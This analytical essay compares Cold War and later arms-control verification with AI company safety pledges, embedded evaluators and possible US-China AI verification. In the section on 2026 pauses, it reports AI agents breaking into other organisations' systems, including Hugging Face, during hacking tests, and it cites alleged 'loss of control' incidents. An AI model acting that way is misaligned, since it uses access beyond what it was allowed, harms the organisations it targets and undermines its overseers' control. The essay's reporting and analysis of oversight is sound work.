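The best-known misunderstanding began on 30 October 1962, when the American negotiator Arthur Dean talked with the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov. Khrushchev later claimed that Dean had offered to accept two to four inspections a year, but Dean insisted he had mentioned only eight to ten. No American record of the conversation exists, though the American interpreter supported Dean.

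On 19 December, Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy that he accepted inspections in principle and would allow two or three a year, which would have settled the matter if Dean had said what Khrushchev claimed. Kennedy wrote of "some misunderstanding" in his reply, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). The United States had already lowered its demand from between 12 and 20 inspections to between eight and ten, and he had hoped that the Soviet Union would raise its offer by a similar amount. Khrushchev answered that he thought inspections unnecessary and had agreed to a few "solely for the purpose of removing the remaining differences". Each leader thus believed that he had just made a large concession and that the other should make the next one.

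When the two sides met in New York in January 1963, Kennedy had privately authorised his chief negotiator, William Foster, to settle at five inspections. The Soviet representatives would discuss only two or three, and in March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add even one. If these were the true limits, no number would have satisfied both governments, and a perfect record of Dean's conversation would not have produced a treaty. The documents can't show whether Khrushchev would have gone to five if he had known that Kennedy would. Burr and Montford think other problems would have prevented an agreement even then, since the two sides had not settled how inspections would work.

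Khrushchev's stated objection to inspection was that it could be used for espionage. Kennedy assured him that he would not use inspections to learn other things about the Soviet Union, but a president who did want to spy would have written the same. American officials had valued inspection partly as a way of getting observers into a closed country. When Western negotiators again offered safeguards in July 1963, Khrushchev compared them to a cat's promise not to eat mice or bacon. Kennedy's offer to accept restrictions on inspectors travelling to a site addressed the objection better than his assurance did, because it would have limited what the inspectors could see.

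Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", a reason for resisting inspection that he could hardly have given in the talks. Coe and Vaynman consider this problem the main obstacle to arms control, and agreeing on a number of inspections would not have removed it.

### A ban that needed no inspectors

In Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew all his concessions on inspection. Within days, the Soviet, US and British governments agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each could detect violations with its own instruments. They left underground tests legal, so they no longer had to agree on inspectors. They signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

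The United States had suggested a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected it until the late spring of 1963. By then the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides, and the Soviet Union was quarrelling with China, which was determined to test a bomb. Kennedy also made a conciliatory speech that June. The treaty shows that leaving out the disputed part can make an agreement possible, but not that this alone was enough.

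The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere and the fallout from them, but it did little to slow the development of weapons because underground tests became routine. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it only on conditions that included continued testing. The treaty also let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests, a clause the White House needed to win over the Senate.

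Joint American and Soviet experiments later did more than the rival claims of 1959 to settle how well instruments could detect underground tests. Egel and Vaynman (2021) report in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that these experiments led both governments to new conclusions about what the instruments could measure. They add that a government's view of how much secrecy it needs can also change, as the Soviet leadership's did in the mid-1980s.

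### An offer that the other side accepted

In 1984, the American Vice President, George Bush, presented a draft treaty banning chemical weapons that would have allowed inspections at short notice "anytime, anywhere". *Unfinished Business*, a history of the later test-ban talks from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev indicated in 1988 that he was willing to agree. Arms controllers and intelligence agencies in Washington then argued over whether the United States could accept its own proposal. In July 1991, the United States put forward a much weaker and slower procedure. Most of its allies opposed the change, while China, India, Iran and Pakistan gave it guarded approval.

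Some observers think that the 1984 proposal was never serious and was meant to embarrass a Soviet government that was certain to refuse. Another explanation, which UNIDIR considers compatible with the first, is that the defence and intelligence agencies and the chemical industry examined the drawbacks only when a treaty seemed within reach. Either way, the proposal was cheap talk as long as the United States expected the Soviet Union to refuse. When Gorbachev accepted, the United States had to decide whether to stand by its proposal.

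Australia and Britain helped to find a compromise, which negotiators call managed access. Inspectors could demand access at short notice, but the inspected state could protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was found to have evaded nuclear inspectors, which strengthened the case for wide powers of inspection and helped the compromise succeed.

### Who has to find the votes

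Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets any member state request a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory. The inspected state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the border. The Executive Council, a committee of member states, can stop the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if three quarters of all its members find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The requesting state and the inspected state take no part in this decision, and preparations continue while the Council deliberates. If the requesting state has abused the procedure, the Council considers whether it should pay any of the inspection's costs.

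Negotiators on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) used the term "red light" for a rule that lets an inspection go ahead unless the Council stops it, and "green light" for a rule that requires enough members to approve the inspection first. The table applies the main proposals to the CTBT's 51-member Council.

| Rule | Supporters | Members who can ensure an inspection |
|---|---|---|
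| Goes ahead unless three quarters object | Iran, for a first phase | 13, by not objecting |
| More than half must approve | The chairman's draft, which the United States accepted | 26 |
| 30 must approve | The final treaty | 30 |
| Two thirds must approve | China at first, Russia, Israel | 34 |
| Three quarters must approve | An option for India and Pakistan | 39 |

The choice of rule matters most when many members abstain, because an abstention helps the accuser under the red-light rule and the accused under the final treaty. If 20 members wanted an inspection, 15 opposed it and 16 abstained, the inspection would go ahead under the red-light rule but not under the final treaty.

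Governments mostly chose the rule that suited the role they expected to play. The United States expected to make accusations and wanted inspectors to arrive quickly, before aftershocks stopped and short-lived radioactive gases dispersed. China feared espionage and thought the United States and its allies would outnumber it on the Council. Israel, which usually sided with the United States, was closer to China on this question because it worried hostile neighbours would demand to inspect its nuclear facility at Dimona. Pakistan questioned the need for speed, arguing that a well-hidden test would leave few aftershocks or gases to find.

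Iran's draft let a first inspection begin almost automatically, but only on the basis of data from the treaty's own monitoring stations. The United States wanted to use any information, including intelligence from its satellites and other national sources. China and Pakistan, which both said that false American intelligence had harmed them in the past, wanted to exclude all such intelligence. A government could therefore protect itself either by limiting the evidence or by raising the number of votes needed to approve an inspection.

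In the final bargain, the chairman, Jaap Ramaker, allowed national intelligence consistent with international law, a phrase the negotiators understood to exclude spying. China then got the voting threshold raised to 30 from the simple majority of 26 that the chairman had proposed, though it had wanted 34. North America, Western Europe and Eastern Europe together have 17 seats. If all 17 members voted together, they would need 13 more votes under the final rule, compared with nine under the chairman's proposal.

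Stephen Ledogar of the United States had said that a ban on national intelligence would make the treaty unacceptable to his government, and Sha Zukang of China had called the voting rule a "make or break" issue. Ledogar got what he asked for, but Sha settled for four votes fewer than China wanted. China also accepted the use of national intelligence, after saying in 1995 that it would not. The United States had insisted that nobody reopen the chairman's text, but then agreed to reopen it for China.

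Ledogar could argue that he could not give way because the treaty needed the Senate's consent. This made his threat more believable than a similar one from a government that answered to no legislature. The Senate later rejected the treaty despite the concession.

The negotiators also limited the damage that a slow vote could do. Inspectors must reach the site within a week of a request. Once an inspection has begun, stopping it normally takes a majority of the Council, or 26 votes, so a government that loses the first vote cannot win simply by delaying. Drilling, however, requires a new vote.

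The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme addressed delay more directly by setting a 24-day limit for disputes over access to a suspected site. If Iran and the inspectors could not agree, a joint commission could decide by vote. Such a delay matters less when inspectors are looking for material that leaves lasting traces than when they are looking for a gas that disperses.

The negotiators hoped that challenge inspections would deter violations because an inspection could come at any time. A rule that succeeded in this way would give states few reasons to request inspections, so the number of requests would not show which rule works best.

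### From consensus to a vote in 1996

The test-ban negotiators at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva still had to get the text adopted. The Conference decides by consensus, so it could not approve the text when India refused to accept it.

Australia then took the text from Geneva, where further bargaining probably could not have secured its adoption, to the UN General Assembly, which could decide by vote. According to the Assembly's record, Australia asked in a letter of 22 August 1996 for the Assembly to take up the test ban again. The Assembly adopted the text on 10 September, less than three weeks later.

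But the vote could not oblige any government to join. The treaty also takes effect only after certain named states have ratified it, so any one of them can block it. ADST (2016), an American archive of interviews with diplomats, listed eight that had still not ratified it two decades later. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed it, while India, North Korea and Pakistan had not. The treaty is still not in force, so its Executive Council cannot order inspections. The 30-vote rule, over which China and the United States nearly failed to agree on a treaty, has never been used.

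Voting therefore allowed the text to be adopted despite the holdout, but it could not bring the treaty into force. If the treaty had needed, say, any 100 ratifications, no single state could have kept it out of force, but it might have come into force without the states whose tests mattered most. The governments that insisted on naming those states would rather risk having no treaty in force than risk binding themselves while a rival remained free to test.

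The vote still gave governments a fixed text to sign, and the five nuclear powers that belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) all signed that text in 1996. It provides for 321 monitoring stations that detect tremors, sound waves and radioactive material. In 2003, Burr and Montford wrote that instruments could detect tests above one kiloton in any environment with high probability, which makes on-site inspection less important than it was in 1963.

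It is harder to say how many tests the treaty has prevented. The United States kept to its moratorium after the Senate rejected the treaty, and ADST reported that it was still doing so in 2016. But a moratorium began in the early 1990s, before the treaty was written, so the treaty cannot have caused it, though signing may have made it harder to abandon. India and Pakistan, which had not signed, tested weapons after the Assembly's vote.

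### Sanctions that return unless the Council votes

The Iran agreement of 2015 lifted United Nations sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. It also contained a procedure for restoring them, known as snapback:

1. A party to the agreement notifies the UN Security Council that it believes another party has seriously failed to keep its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution that continues the relief from sanctions.
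3. If it passes none, the old sanctions return.

A Security Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Under the usual procedure, Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions on Iran. Under snapback, one government's complaint would restore the sanctions unless the Council passed a resolution to continue relief, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Neither Iran nor its supporters could therefore stop the sanctions from returning by themselves.

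Egel and Vaynman saw an advantage in this design. Parties usually punish a serious violation by leaving the treaty, which ends it for everyone. Snapback allowed the other parties to punish Iran without withdrawing, and Iran could regain sanctions relief by returning to compliance.

France, Germany and Britain started the snapback procedure on 28 August 2025. They said that Iran had clearly and deliberately broken the agreement and that nobody was monitoring some important sites. The Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* reports that they offered to spend the 30 days negotiating an extension. The right to use snapback was due to expire in October, so they might have lost their strongest threat if they had waited for Iran to act on its promises.

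On 19 September, the Council rejected a resolution to continue sanctions relief for Iran, with four votes in favour (Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan), nine against and two abstentions (Mishra, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, 2025). A week later, China and Russia proposed postponing the decision for six months, until 18 April 2026 (Security Council Report, *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions*, 2025). That draft also won only four votes, and the sanctions were due to return on the evening of 27 September, New York time (Reuters, *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails at UN*, 2025).

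Neither resolution came close to nine votes, so no permanent member had to use its veto. The default was still decisive, because under the usual procedure Russia or China could have blocked new sanctions even if all nine governments that opposed continued relief had voted for them.

The threat seems to have produced some concessions. Before the deadline, Iran signed a new agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitor nuclear programmes. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* reports that Iran's foreign minister also offered inspectors limited access to enrichment sites. The Europeans wanted full access, an account of about 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and direct talks between Iran and the United States. The two sides did not reach agreement, even though snapback had fixed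 the consequence of failing to do so.

Not everyone accepted the result, either. All members of the Council had endorsed the procedure in 2015, before they knew when a party would use it or who would object. Ten years later, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, Russia argued that there were no legal or procedural grounds for using it. China blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal from the agreement, and Iran denied any breach. Britain replied that the rules required only a notification from a party that believed a serious breach had occurred. Sanctions work only if governments apply them, so a procedure that nobody can block may still have little effect if large states consider its result invalid.

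The episode is a poor test of whether snapback deters violations, because little of the bargain was left by the time the Europeans used the procedure. The United States had left the agreement years earlier and restored its own sanctions, which removed much of Iran's reason to comply. France said that Iran had stopped implementing its commitments in 2019 and had exceeded every limit. Iran and Israel had also fought a 12-day war in June 2025.

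### What a count of agreements adds

These cases are well known because something dramatic happened in them. One case is enough to show that a government may retreat from its own demand for inspections when its rival accepts, but well-known cases like these are a poor guide to how often this happens.

*Who Watches* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), a short comparison published by Uppsala University, covers 99 arrangements for checking compliance in 31 agreements from 1959 to 2015 and records who did the checking.

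| Who inspects | Agreements between two parties | Agreements among more than two |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 95% | 53% |
| A body created by the treaty or an outside body | 5% | 47% |

Such bodies carried out nine of the 13 challenge inspections in the data but ran only 21% of all arrangements. By these figures, about 43% of the arrangements they ran provided for challenges, compared with about 5% of those run by the parties. When states provide for accusations at all, they therefore usually leave them to an institution, as they did in the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties.

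The researchers infer that an institution's credibility matters most when relations are hostile. The data also fit a simpler explanation. Two states that suspect each other can threaten to leave their agreement, whereas a member of a large treaty has less to gain from leaving over one violator and needs another way to pursue a complaint. The 99 arrangements are also not independent of one another, because several often come from the same treaty.

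Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments begin by inspecting AI laboratories directly while they build an international inspectorate for the longer term. Their count shows that direct inspection is common in bilateral agreements, but it doesn't measure whether the inspections found or deterred violations. It also includes only agreements that governments concluded, so it omits the comprehensive test ban that Kennedy and Khrushchev failed to reach and every other negotiation that broke down over inspectors. The data therefore cannot show which arrangements make an agreement more likely.

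## The record of AI safety pledges and testing agreements

AI companies have mostly made promises, whereas governments that bargain over weapons can write inspections into a treaty. Much of what outsiders know about whether the companies kept their promises comes from the companies themselves. Others can learn more from a pledge if the company has to give something up to make it, if someone can check it and if the company can't easily withdraw it. Even a pledge that a company keeps may change nothing, because the company may already have been doing what it promised.

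### The White House commitments of 2023

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to let outsiders probe their models for dangerous flaws, to report what the models could do and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Breaking a commitment carried no penalty, and the White House set up no system to monitor compliance.

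Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers independently scored each company. They agreed on 76% of the answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

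The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Companies did best on promises that suited them anyway. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to sell the models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The article also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks.)

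Most companies received full marks on the commitment to watermark audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. If that commitment were excluded, the overall average score would fall to about 47%.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and describing defences against theft in detail might help thieves. High scores can also mislead. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect.

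The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to the commitments. Outside testing is a likely example. OpenAI has described supporting independent tests of early versions of its models since it launched GPT-4, four months before it promised the White House such tests.

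### Pledges that depend on what rivals do

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks that set limits on acceptable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Keeping this promise could be very expensive, but each company set its own limits, judged for itself whether it had reached them, and could rewrite its framework later. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published such frameworks in 2023.

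Anthropic originally pledged in its framework to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed this pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might become less safe.

OpenAI's framework has contained a similar provision since April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promises to confirm beforehand that the risks have changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to remain more protective than the rival.

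Both companies have a point, since a company that would lose by testing alone can reasonably refuse to promise to test regardless of what its rival does. Conditional commitments can also produce cooperation, for example when two companies each adopt a rule to test only if the other has adopted the same rule.

The companies' conditions work less well than that rule. Nothing carries them out automatically, and each company decides for itself whether its condition holds. They also release a company from its duties when a rival behaves badly, but give the rival little reason to behave well. Only one company at a time can have a significant lead over all the others, so even if every company adopted Anthropic's condition, it would bind at most one of them, and none in a close race. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment is probably the most useful part of its provision, because outsiders could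 at least compare the announcement with the rival's system.

### Pauses and new promises in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. After another incident on 20 September, it suspended most work in which its most capable models could use tools. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

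These pauses delayed the companies' work, so they are better evidence of concern than a statement. But a company that cared only about avoiding another scandal might have paused too. The public had to rely on the companies' own accounts of what had stopped, and each company decided when to start again. The pauses also followed incidents, so they don't show that earlier pledges were working.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed only to bringing in evaluators, the one step it could take alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment and to give evaluators "employee-like access".

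On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and behaviour, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The one-page accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord also leaves open how the reviews should work, as Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* points out, so a company could keep this promise while giving its evaluators very little access.

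### What evaluators may see and publish

Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had also supported their independence. But Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports.

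Anthropic's position seems to have softened within days. On 15 October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the company had started to give employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. An evaluator could see this information and publish only its conclusions, much as a trusted third party could inspect a state's weapons without revealing the state's other secrets.

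A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares their terms with those of METR and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio at Anthropic. It draws on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and two news reports on the criticism of OpenAI's programme, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

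| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to the company's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | No veto on findings; narrow redactions that METR can publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs approval |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, narrower than METR had proposed | After redactions |
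| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months with selected models and records | After redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected safety tests | After redactions; nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models during training | After redactions; mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Both companies have admitted evaluators, but OpenAI has not given them the access Altman promised. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with others. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen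 its relationships with the assessors.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI has plausibly kept the accord, which is the vaguer of the two promises. This illustrates why Wang and colleagues recommend that pledges specify what would count as fulfilling them. Altman made his pledge in public, so OpenAI lost some credibility by retreating from it, but evidently not enough to make the company keep it, at least in the first phase.

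Under its terms, Transluce cannot publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models, which outsiders know least about, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. But Transluce can ask for more access and will publicly report what OpenAI refused. This puts some pressure on OpenAI, even though it may have innocent reasons for some refusals.

Evaluators also have to consider whether a company will invite them back. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated OpenAI. They had planned to spend two days there but needed six, and they received a more complete set of the agents' records only on their last visit. They said they stood by their findings, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted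 the report.

Money can create a similar bias. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its assessment. But the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and already runs a joint business group with it. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it could still lose business by offending it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

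Rivals can also test each other's models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* describes one such exchange, whose results the two companies published in August 2025. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models were, overall, at least as well aligned as its own, which is believable because Anthropic had no commercial reason to say so. But both companies had already released the models, so the tests revealed little about the systems they were still developing.

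### The first reports from inside Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

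In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that it could publish its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would show rivals how to go faster. This reason is plausible, so the redactions don't imply that the hidden evidence is damaging. But readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence that, by METR's own account, had several plausible interpretations.

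McCandlish also said that the investigation had begun well before the September pledge and was separate from it. The investigation shows what an evaluator can achieve with deep access, but it does not show that the pledge caused Anthropic to grant that access.

In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that the models it had by mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with less access could hardly have raised this objection, and an evaluator that needed approval to publish might not have been able to raise it publicly.

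A related threshold in Anthropic's framework shows how much discretion a company can leave itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic will have met it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation, thinks it already has. METR's estimate can't settle the question, because its range includes values above and below 2 and its baseline may differ from Anthropic's.

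Anthropic's warning to investors is more than cheap talk, because investors can sue a company that misleads them in such a filing. Anthropic faces no comparable penalty if it misjudges a threshold in its safety framework.

The findings also show that Anthropic accelerated in the year its chief executive called for a slower pace. Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow down and had not committed Anthropic to doing so alone, so this isn't quite a broken promise. Nearly all of the measured acceleration also came before his essay. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, but each company would still prefer its rivals to slow down while it continued.

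### Rules that companies cannot withdraw

The companies intended their 2023 commitments to last only until binding rules covered the same issues. The European Union has such rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from companies that provide these models, examine the models and order changes. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can't end these duties by publishing a new policy, though it could stop selling its models in Europe.

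The deterrent effect of fines still depends on whether the Commission finds violations. Suppose a company has a turnover of €50 billion, so the largest possible fine is €1.5 billion, and skipping a required test would save it €300 million. Even if the Commission always imposed the largest fine, it would deter the company only if the chance of detection was above 20%.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, so a company will no longer be able to avoid one by declining to invite an auditor. As with the voluntary assessments, how much the audits reveal will depend partly on who chooses and pays the auditor and on what the auditor may publish.

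Lawsuits can also reveal evidence a company would prefer to keep private. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, but a court can order OpenAI to hand over documents that its assessors could only request.

### Checking an agreement between states

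National laws and company pledges don't bind foreign rivals. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced both a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called simply an AI dialogue. Such talks may help the two governments avoid misunderstandings, but they place no limits on either country's systems.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, examines how the two countries might verify an agreement. In his example, each would have to declare any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on certain chips, and let the other monitor it. Companies and data centres would keep records that they could not secretly alter. A joint body would compare the records with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong.

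Large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of power, which makes them easier to find than most software. But a country could still evade the agreement by hiding a data centre or dividing one run among several companies. It could also develop more efficient methods, so that a run below the limit produced a system the limit was meant to catch. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this last problem is serious, because METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration.

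Monitoring can also reveal secrets, as in nuclear arms control. Daley argues that AI makes this problem worse, because each attempt to solve one part of the problem can aggravate another:

1. A country that fears espionage restricts what monitors can see.
2. The restrictions leave more doubt about whether it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use this doubt to demand more intrusive monitoring.
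4. More intrusive monitoring increases the fear of espionage.

Better AI can speed up this cycle. A system that is good at detecting a forbidden training run may also be good at working out a laboratory's plans from harmless-looking records, including those collected years earlier. Daley therefore wants monitoring systems that let the inspected country verify what data they collect, keep and pass on. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

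Governments would also have to decide how much doubt is acceptable, since this is a political question that technology can't settle. As with the number of inspections in the test-ban talks, they would have to agree on how large a hidden training run the system must be able to detect, and how quickly. A warning is no use if it comes after someone has trained and copied the model.

Specialists disagree about how closely AI resembles nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use nuclear arms control as their main model because it offers the longest record of hostile superpowers building ways to verify agreements. But they acknowledge large differences. Private companies lead AI development, and the technology may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. Inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one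 by measuring its radiation, but no accepted measurement shows what an AI system will do. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that arms control is not yet ready for military AI and that AI researchers should help develop it. Meanwhile, governments could try measures that increase openness without imposing limits.

Daley accepts the analogy as a source of methods but not as a guide to what states will want. Some Cold War agreements worked partly because each side accepted that the other could destroy it. If a country expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance, it has little reason to let its rival see how far ahead it is, even if monitoring improves.

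The two articles also differ on how visible AI development is. Fujimoto and Benz, following an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, describe AI as digital technology that advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. Daley emphasises that the largest training runs are visible industrial projects. They disagree partly because they have different kinds of agreement in mind. Inspectors could probably find a large data centre, but to enforce a limit on military uses they would also need to know what the software was doing.

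Daley suggests that scientists and companies start testing monitoring methods before governments negotiate a treaty. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, and negotiators later used their work in the treaty's verification system. But that work took two decades, so he recommends short rounds of tests to measure what a method detects and what sensitive information it reveals. Each country could first run these tests separately.
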